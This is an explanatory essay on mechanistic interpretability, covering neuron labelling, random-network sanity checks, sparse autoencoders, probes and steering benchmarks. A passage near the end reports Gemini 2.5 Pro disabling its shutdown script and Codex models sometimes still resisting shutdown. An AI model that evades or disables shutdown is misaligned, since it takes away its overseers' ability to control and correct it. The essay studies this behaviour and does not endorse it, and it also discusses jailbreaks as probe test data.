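That test is fairly easy. Given the description "Colorado", a judge can tell a passage about Denver from a random one about cooking, but might do much worse if the other passage were about Utah. Nearly everything a model reads is also random text. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage, the judge would flag more than 50 passages by mistake for each one it flagged correctly.

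Simulation is a stricter test of a description. The researchers switched a neuron off, measured the damage, and then put in activations that a model had predicted token by token from the description. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. If 80% of the total damage were repairable, for example, the simulation would have repaired 58% of the total.

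The agents also used descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This may be the most persuasive of these results, because it would be hard to do with a wrong description. Across the tests, the model depended more on stronger activations, and the descriptions fitted them better.

None of these scores shows by itself that neurons are special. A researcher could pick a random direction in the space of activations, which is a random mixture of neurons, and have an agent describe it. If those descriptions worked as well as the ones for neurons, the scores would reflect the agent's skill and not the network's structure. Tigges and colleagues therefore included random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute. The control matters because Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that single neurons in image networks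 were no easier to interpret than random combinations of them, according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the history of the idea.

Other directions can also explain a network better than neurons do. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in the image network AlexNet with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The most important components gave a more complete account of the network than the most important neurons did, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could attribute this result to its architecture too. The result is still a reason not to assume that what he found in modern models holds for every network.

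### The same test on 23 models

Goodfire sells interpretability and gains if people believe neural networks are readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with the company about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This makes outside checks more valuable, though it is not evidence that the results are wrong.

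One, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), was posted on the forum LessWrong on 28 November. The researchers fixed the damage at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed, instead of fixing the share of neurons to keep. They tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that every neuron is available for every token.

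In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many on each token.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
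| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Goodfire can cite the falling share of neurons needed per token as a sign that larger models are cleaner, but the rising number matters more to someone who has to explain a prediction. If researchers understood 97% of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token, they would still have more than 8,000 left to explain.

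inneratom-ai also looked again at the model Goodfire had tested. Once they counted the shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons and not 7.8%. When they ranked all the neurons together, it needed 12% to stay within the same loss.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a neuron can look selective simply because the router sends its expert only certain kinds of token. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The researchers have not run this check on Goodfire's model, whose routing depends less on which token is being processed. They are also preparing a labelling study to test the 90% claim, which their work on sparsity does not address.

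### What a neuron adds to the output

Most of these tests concern what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked instead at what a neuron contributes when it fires. A neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. They put these lists into words using the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a way to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.

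The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same neuron. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for a question about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel, John. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but not if judged by its output, because it adds "John" in both cases. An automated description of when this neuron activates, published by the research lab Transluce in 2024, does not mention John.

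Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is good evidence that neurons don't combine concepts arbitrarily, because a neuron adds the same concepts whenever it fires with the same sign, so one that stood for two unrelated concepts would have to add both each time. The result depends on the J-lens, however. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that noisy data can corrupt the lens's readings, and they have built an improved version.

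The researchers also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If each layer encoded information differently, a description of a neuron in one layer would not help much in tracing its effect on the next.

Their third finding was that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons mostly stood for concepts related to the fact. Because facts are spread across many neurons, a researcher could recognise the parts of a fact without finding any one place to remove it.

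### Where superposition might remain

Linda Linsefors reaches a similar conclusion about neurons from theory in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), arguing that a well-trained language model with no spare capacity probably uses something like superposition in its residual stream but not in its neurons.

One of her reasons is that overlapping features interfere with each other, which creates noise. A network can tolerate some noise when storing information, but she expects there would be too much if it also computed with overlapping features in every layer. Correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. The residual stream also needs compression much more, since all the layers have to share it.

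Her last reason is empirical. Bushnaq and colleagues split a small model's weights into pieces and found fewer active pieces in the layers of neurons than there were neurons. If a network has fewer functions to perform than it has neurons, no neuron has to perform more than one.

On this view, Cammarata could be right about neurons even if superposition remained a problem elsewhere in the model. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, seems to hold a similar view. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he thinks the layers of neurons are already fairly tractable but that researchers will need other tools for the residual stream and attention.

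### Described neurons and explained behaviour

The sharpest objections are that labelling a neuron falls far short of explaining a model. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three of them. Christopher Potts called the post little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, said people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings, and objected that the post gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

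Potts wrote before Tigges and colleagues had published, and "hunch" is too harsh for their results. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. If researchers had an accurate label for every neuron that fired when Claude completed the sentence about Dallas, the labels would show that neurons for Texas were active, but not whether the model used Texas to reach Austin or had memorised the answer. Lindsey and colleagues had to intervene to settle that.

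Circuits are supposed to close this gap. inneratom-ai credits researchers at Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful. Tigges and colleagues trace two circuits by which a model tells a neuron's different meanings apart. These circuits explain particular computations, and the 90% figure does not measure how many others could be explained. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken his claims too far. He says the good news is not a full solution, and that he does not yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

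Another objection concerns the texts researchers use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but argues that the test of a theory is how well it handles unfamiliar cases. The post asks how well the neuron descriptions work on gibberish, jailbreaks, odd strings that make models misbehave, and puzzles whose rules a model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation should tell people more about what a model will do than reading the prompt would.

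Nanda's team would judge readable neurons by whether they help with a task. There is some early evidence that they do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons by their descriptions and used them without further training. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods did.

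## Findings that failed on random networks or new data

A description of a neuron can sound right even if it has nothing to do with what the network learned. One way to check is to run the method that produced it on a network that has learned nothing, usually a copy with random weights. Suppose the method gives convincing explanations for 90% of the features in the trained network and 85% of those in the random one. With no other clue about its source, a convincing explanation then has only a 51% chance of coming from the trained network, so it is almost no evidence about learning.

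Another check is to test an explanation on data other than the data that suggested it. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument from the field's record relies heavily on methods that looked good until they failed checks like these.

### Artificial images

Feature visualization adjusts an image to make a neuron fire strongly. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues asked whether the resulting images show how a network handles real photographs. They used the last layer of InceptionV1, where each neuron stands for a known class, such as "cat". If the image made for the "cat" neuron shows how the network handles photographs of cats, it should activate mostly the same neurons in earlier layers as those photographs do.

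They measured this on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The artificial images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and higher only in the last third. The network therefore processed these images largely differently from photographs of real cats, even though both activated the cat neuron.

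Geirhos and colleagues also made a network produce plainly wrong images by adding a small circuit that recognises artificial images. The image for a neuron that responds to feathers in photographs, for example, became a donut. When they did this to the whole last layer, accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The trick works because the image shows what activates a neuron most, which reveals little about its response to anything else. The researchers recommend using the images to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them.

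Cammarata's new interpretation of the cat-and-car neuron avoids part of this problem, because his group's images took the same paths through the network as real photographs. The older work on curve neurons is also better supported than the result might suggest, since Olah and colleagues tested those neurons in other ways too.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input. A map that depends on what the network learned should change as random weights replace the learned ones.

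Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same map as the network's trained weights were replaced with random ones. On a photograph of a bird, they still outlined the bird after all the weights had been randomized. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar pictures.

The researchers then shuffled the labels on the training images and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels. They compare this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If an explanation stays the same when a network is trained on random diagnoses, it cannot have explained how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis. Guided Backpropagation's maps changed in this test, but they still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

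Other methods did better. Maps based on plain gradients, which measure how much a small change to each pixel would change the answer, changed substantially in both tests. For a method called integrated gradients, the bird's outline remained visible in the random network's map, but the pixels marked as counting for or against the answer no longer matched those in the original map. Someone who looked only at the picture would have missed this change. A later re-test, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that all the tested methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to randomization.

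Saliency maps do not identify parts inside a network, so their failures are evidence against mechanistic interpretability only by analogy. But the analogy is close, since people had trusted the maps because they looked right.

### A BERT neuron with three meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied neurons in Google's language model BERT by reading the ten sentences that activated a neuron most strongly. On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded to people asking what a song means. On passages from Wikipedia, it responded to historical events, or perhaps to sentences that begin with a date. On novels, the top sentences described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

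To see how common this was, two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences came from the top of a ranking or were a random sample. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-ranked sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of the random samples. Because random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, the result isn't good evidence that neurons have meanings. The neurons they examined showed an average of 2.5 different patterns each across four datasets.

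The researchers trace the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences near each other, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences that lie furthest in any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours, which tend to share a topic. This pattern is real, but it comes from the dataset as much as from the neuron.

Some meanings did carry over between the datasets. The researchers also tracked how often particular words appeared as a neuron's activation rose. For about 6% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more common, or steadily less common, in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. That is roughly twice the rate expected if the two datasets had nothing in common.

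The obvious remedy is to use more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) cites the illusion as a reason to check that each neuron's examples come from at least two sources. It notes that the examples could still mislead if, for example, the strongest were all ordinary prose and not code. Goodfire's agents went further by writing new text to activate a neuron, a test that a description fitting only one dataset should often fail.

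### The letters in Chinchilla's circuit

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested their own circuit on new data in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), which studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions. The model has to work out which answer is right and then give its letter. A 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter only 26% of the time, barely better than guessing among four options, while the large model did so 68% of the time.

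The researchers found 32 attention heads and 13 layers of neurons that act directly on the output. When they copied the activations of these heads and layers from one question into another, the model mostly gave the letter that was correct for the first question. Some of the heads attend to the correct letter and copy it to the output. These heads seem to locate it using a signal for "the Nth item in a list", which the researchers could compress to three dimensions without loss of performance.

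If that description is right, the signal should work for any list. It still worked with new punctuation and without the prompt's introduction. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, such as O, E, B and P, the compressed signal recovered only a third to a half of the loss. Chinchilla itself did badly with the numbers 1 to 4, so that version provides little evidence for or against the explanation.

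This is a milder failure than finding meaning in a random direction. The researchers' description of the heads is right for ordinary questions and partly right for new ones, but it is too general because part of the signal is specific to the letters A to D. Lieberum and colleagues expect the difference to matter for unusual inputs, such as a list labelled 1, 2, C, D. A safety team relying on the description would be most likely to go wrong on untested inputs.

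### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the random-network check to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a language model describe them. The language model then used each description to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature.

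In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were very similar. Scores dropped almost to chance when the researchers gave each word a new set of random numbers every time it appeared, which shows that the test can produce low scores. The smallest models showed a clearer gap between trained and random versions, as Bricken and colleagues had found for a one-layer model in 2023, so a method can pass this control on a small model and still fail it on a larger one.

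A random network can have interpretable features because it passes on information about its input. If "Tuesday" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, random layers will turn it into another fairly consistent list, and an SAE can find a feature for "Tuesday". The description of that feature would be correct, but the network would not have learned it in training. In line with this, the features in random networks mostly fired on one or a few words at every layer. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests that they were more abstract, but the standard scores did not reflect this difference.

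Heap and colleagues show that a high average score is not evidence of learned computation. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models beyond what they find in random ones. Their result leaves open whether any particular feature is meaningful, so a skeptic who cites it as proof that SAE features are illusory overstates it.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized part of the SAE instead. They froze the features' directions at random values in one version and the weights that determine when each feature fires in another. In a third, they let the directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. The partly random SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary ones.

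| Test | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These baselines are less random than they sound, because the rest of the SAE is still trained. In the third version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. An SAE can still learn a good deal within that limit, because a direction can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept it began perpendicular to (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). By comparison, two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of the Gemma model used typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

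The researchers' other experiment is harder to rebut. They made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on it. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, the kind OpenAI used on GPT-4, recovered 43%. It recovered 99.9% when all the features were equally common, but the 43% is more relevant to someone searching for a rare and dangerous behaviour.

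### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to track the photographs. The error came from testing many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If researchers test 10,000 spots and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 500 will seem active even if none are.

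*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem with deeper causes. One of its experiments trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using BERT's activations, then did the same with 100 copies of BERT that had random weights. The test of significance is simple:

p = (1 + k) / (100 + 1)

where k is the number of random copies on which the probe does at least as well as on the real BERT. At every layer, the probe on the real model did much better than guessing. At no layer did it do significantly better than the probes on random copies.

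The choice of control affects the conclusion. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words as they enter the model, already accounted for about 45% of the variation. When the embeddings were passed through random layers, the figure was about 38%. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the model. The model had learned geographic information, because its embeddings were learned too, but its later layers added little. Randomizing the embeddings as well would have tested whether the model as a whole had learned this information, rather than how much its layers added.

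The paper proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the measured effect of a drug. They would state which questions about the model the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measure error. The best explanation is the one with the lowest average error over those questions. They would also report that error, how much the explanation changes with different data or settings, and whether a random network yields an equally good explanation. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

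The paper argues that judging a method by whether it helps with a task, as pragmatists might, can also mislead if the test has no control. A probe for film reviews may be useful, but if it works equally well on a random network, its success does not depend on what the model's layers learned.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

More data cannot settle which explanation is right if several fit perfectly. The paper on dead salmons gives a small example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either is 1. Suppose researchers test a proposed circuit by setting everything outside it to zero. A passes alone, B passes alone, and both pass together. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B.

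Researchers can break the tie by setting the input to 0 and forcing one part to 1. The real network then outputs 1, whichever part they force.

| Proposed circuit | Ordinary inputs | Prediction when A is forced to 1 | Prediction when B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Correct | 1 (correct) | 0 (wrong) |
| B alone | Correct | 0 (wrong) | 1 (correct) |
| A and B | Correct | 1 (correct) | 1 (correct) |

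In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found 85 different circuits that each perfectly reproduced the behaviour of a toy network computing XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Most of these circuits could be interpreted in many ways. An exhaustive search is possible in a network this small but not in a language model, so nobody knows how many rival circuits a large model contains. Self-repair suggests that large models often have more than one route to an answer.

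Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to improve a model's answers can use any circuit that gives them enough control, but switching off a dangerous behaviour requires finding every route to it. In the example above, removing A alone would change nothing.

### What interventions add

Defenders can reply that most of these failures concern correlations, and that changing a model's internals is a stronger test. The Dallas experiment supports them, because replacing the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California made it answer "Sacramento", and a random network could not name a state capital.

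But interventions can mislead too. The paper on dead salmons cites work by Sutter and colleagues, who used sufficiently flexible methods to match an algorithm to a network's activations and found that the match held up under intervention even in random networks. The targeted edits by Korznikov and colleagues are a more direct problem for SAEs, because partly random features worked as well as learned ones. A successful edit shows that a direction carries information the model uses, but that direction may not be one of the model's own units. The Dallas result is therefore good evidence that the model used the state to reach the capital, but weaker evidence that "Texas" is a single feature inside it.

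### Who runs the controls

Interpretability researchers found many of these problems themselves. Nanda co-authored the Chinchilla study, which reported the weakness of its own explanation. He also helped show in 2023 that one kind of intervention can succeed by activating a pathway the model does not normally use. These cases are good evidence that the field can correct its mistakes, but the corrections have sometimes been slow. Geirhos and colleagues wrote that feature visualization, which researchers had used since 2009, still lacked good sanity checks.

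Some researchers now report the randomization check when they introduce a saliency-map method. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents maps that stop showing the bird in the input image as soon as any layer is randomized. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) report the same kind of test on their own maps.

In recent studies of neurons in language models, Tigges and colleagues used random directions as a control, and inneratom-ai ran a control for the effect of routing. But according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers who test an algorithm by swapping activations between inputs usually report a single accuracy figure with no measure of uncertainty.

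The compute required is a poor reason to leave out controls. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value of 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If that is impractical for a large model, researchers can shuffle the labels or randomly rotate the activations at one layer, which takes at most one extra run of the model.

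## Comparisons with simpler methods on practical tasks

An explanation can pass every control for randomness and still have no practical use if a simpler method does the same job. Comparisons with simpler methods were a major reason Nanda's team at Google DeepMind turned away from SAEs in 2025.

### Detecting harmful requests

Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check SAEs against, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues looked for a task they could describe without mentioning interpretability. In March 2025 they reported on whether SAEs help detect harmful requests to a chatbot.

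They predicted that probes on SAE features would do better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data. A linear probe can put weight on every activation in a layer, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe limited to a few SAE features can pick up fewer of them. If those features stand for things like danger and violence, the probe should keep working when the wording changes.

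The researchers collected harmful and harmless prompts and made them harder to tell apart. They wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks and made others harmless, for example by asking the model only to count the words in the text. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, with new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmful requests harmless. They labeled each prompt by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model refused it.

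They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe, which used the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B, scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new data. Probes that used a single SAE feature did much worse. Probes with about 20 features did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar data but distinctly worse on the new data, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

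The SAEs might have lacked features specific to conversations, so the researchers trained them further on chat data. That closed only about half the gap. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which let the probe use everything the SAE had kept. With the original SAE, the score fell by only 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on the new data, to about 0.95. On the new data, the probe put about 50 in every 1,000 pairs of prompts in the wrong order, instead of about one. The information an SAE fails to reconstruct can therefore matter for safety even if losing it barely affects the score on familiar data.

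Smith and colleagues could not say why the SAE probes did worse. The model may not represent "harmful intent" as a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case better SAEs might not help. The SAEs may also have missed some of the right concepts. Or they may represent accidental patterns as cleanly as real ones, so that limiting a probe to a few features does not favor the real ones. The researchers guess that several of these explanations are true.

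SAEs did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated the two training sets responded to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the main comparison. SAEs therefore contributed to the linear probe's result of 0.999, because the probe might otherwise have learned to detect question marks.

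The team then gave lower priority to research on improving SAEs. It called its own results disheartening but said they weren't enough to justify the change alone. It also considered failures reported by other groups and the small number of successes outside narrow settings, and it speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs. In one version of their article, Hendrycks and Hiscott say that the team deprioritized mechanistic interpretability; in another, they say it deprioritized SAEs, which is correct for March 2025. The team kept SAEs as a tool and planned other interpretability research, such as studying models trained to deceive, so its decision is much weaker evidence against the field than leaving it would have been.

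### A test on 113 datasets

A single task could have been a bad match for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), with Nanda as senior author, tested SAEs on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They looked for an advantage over ordinary probes in conditions where those probes should struggle: little training data, few examples of one answer, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data.

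In the first two of these conditions, they imagined a practitioner who has five ordinary methods and picks whichever does best on a validation set, a batch of examples set aside for that choice. They then added SAE probes to the options and measured whether the practitioner's final test results improved. Picking the winner on the final test would be misleading, because with enough methods one will do well by luck. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash and Josh, who led the study, admit that this briefly fooled them, and that SAEs seemed to win on some very noisy datasets until they chose the methods properly.

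Adding SAE probes did not improve results on average. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result got slightly worse. A validation set would be unreliable for choosing a probe when labels were wrong or test data was unfamiliar, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear probe, in those two settings. The SAE probe did worse on average in both.

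One failure resembles the one with the letters in Chinchilla's circuit. An SAE feature described as "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences. On French translations of the same sentences, it scored 0.64 because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. The description was therefore too broad, although it was accurate for English.

The choice of baseline made a large difference. When the SAE probe and the ordinary probe both used only the last token of a prompt, the SAE probe won on 2.2% of datasets. It won on 19.6% when it could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt while the ordinary probe still used only the last token. When the ordinary probe could also use the whole prompt, the SAE probe won on 8.7%.

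Other researchers have reported better results for SAE probes. In 2024 an Anthropic group found that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes at detecting biology-related misuse, and Gallifant and colleagues (2025) found an advantage on safety-related datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that both comparisons used weak baselines. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* more cautiously notes that the studies also chose different features and classifiers, so their results need not conflict and differences in how they read the prompt do not fully explain the gap.

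The study also bears on the dispute about reconstruction error. The researchers tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that newer designs were not significantly better for probing than older ones. Since the newer designs had lower reconstruction error, Subhash and Josh conclude that this measure may be a poor guide to usefulness.

SAEs again did best at finding faults in data. One feature that fires on ungrammatical text conflicted with many labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and those labels were often wrong. Logistic regression exposed the same problem, so finding it did not require an SAE. But on the mislabelled sentences, the feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, which was trained on the bad labels.

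### Steering towards 500 concepts

Probing only reads a model's activations. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, also tested whether methods could change what a model writes. For each of two layers in two Gemma models, they took 500 concepts from a published list of SAE feature labels. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the researchers combined the ratings as a harmonic mean:

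score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. A model therefore scores zero if it mentions the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detecting the concept (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.615 | Not tested |
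| ReFT-r1, a direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | Not applicable | 0.914 |

In AxBench, asking for the concept in the prompt steered the models best. SAEs did poorly, but so did most other methods that edit activations. Steering with the difference between average activations, a simple version of the representation engineering that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, scored about a quarter as high as prompting. This result is a problem for their recommendation, although AxBench does not test the uses they care about most, such as making a model more honest. It gives no evidence that steering with a high-level direction works better than prompting.

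Bad labels caused most of the SAEs' poor performance at detecting concepts. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to find the best feature for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the SAE often had a suitable feature with the wrong label. But counting words scored 0.914, which suggests that the test passages, written by a language model, contained words that made the concepts easy to identify. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a method has detected a concept rather than the words associated with it.

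The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. A direction can track a concept closely without controlling it, so a method's success at one task poorly predicts its success at the other.

### A partial reversal in 2026

If labels were the problem, better ones should improve the results. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features using Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. A feature that fires often in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely in others gets the label "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches between features and tags in each set of posts and ran AxBench's steering test on those features. On several sets of posts, the features scored far above the original SAE result and close to LoRA's result from AxBench, but still below prompting.

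This shows that some SAE features steer well, but AxBench posed a harder problem. It fixed the concepts in advance, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept the features that had matched a tag best. A developer who needs to suppress a particular behaviour cannot choose from the 50 best matches instead. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, so part of the gain came from clearer concepts. The method also needs labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to a model and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

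*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) defends sparse features in another way, by attributing SAEs' poor performance on unfamiliar combinations of concepts to the encoder, which estimates the strength of every feature in one step. For each input, sparse coding instead searches for a small set of directions that add up to the activations. The paper argues that linear probes also fail on unfamiliar combinations when a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions.

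The three colours stored on two neurons show how a probe can fail. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for red on only two mixtures, red with green at (1/2, √3/2) and green with blue at (−1, 0). The probe's boundary runs halfway between these points. Red with blue, at (1/2, −√3/2), is equally far from both, so it falls on the boundary and the probe cannot classify it. A search for at most two colours that add up to this point would find red and blue.

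Real models may store concepts in this way, but the linear probe for harmful requests still scored 0.999 on jailbreaks that were not in its training data, so the weakness barely affected its performance on that task.

### Reading what the model writes

Researchers can sometimes investigate a model's behavior without examining its activations, as Google DeepMind researchers did when Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled its shutdown script. They started by reading the model's written reasoning because methods that examine activations required a lot of compute on such a large model, and they stopped investigating once a clearer instruction solved the problem.

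Nobody tried a circuit or an SAE on the same question, so the case shows that they were unnecessary, not that they would have failed. The researchers did not have to rely on the model's reasoning alone, since they also tested their explanation by changing the prompt. But the test leaves some doubt, because a model that resists shutdown only when it has an excuse would also comply once the instructions removed the excuse.

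Access to model internals might help explain why the Codex models sometimes resisted even with the clearer instruction. Nanda's team speculates that models trained for coding treat the script as a puzzle to solve, but could not investigate this because the models are closed. One team member thinks it plausible that reading and prompting answer many such questions today but will not be enough for future models.

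### What the failures count against

Skeptics see SAEs as another method that looked impressive until someone compared it with a simple alternative. The results most clearly support skepticism about the original hope that SAEs would break a model's activations into a complete set of clean concepts. Smith and colleagues agree that current SAEs are far from doing so and doubt that a set of "true concepts" exists.

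Nanda's team thinks SAEs are good for discovery but a poor choice when researchers already know what they are looking for. *Position* (2025) also distinguishes discovery, which produces new concepts, from probing and steering, which start with a concept that a person supplies. It argues that the negative findings all concern supplied concepts, and suggests using SAEs to look for unknown causes of bias in a model or unknown predictors of health.

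The question marks in the harmless prompts fit this view, since nobody had thought to look for them. But discoveries should also be compared with what simpler methods can find. Kantamneni and colleagues could reproduce their discoveries about datasets by checking which texts activated an ordinary probe most strongly. Subhash and Josh reply that SAEs made this work much easier, and that the simpler check might miss a misleading cue if it were only the second or third most important. Nanda has changed his mind more completely about known targets, telling 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

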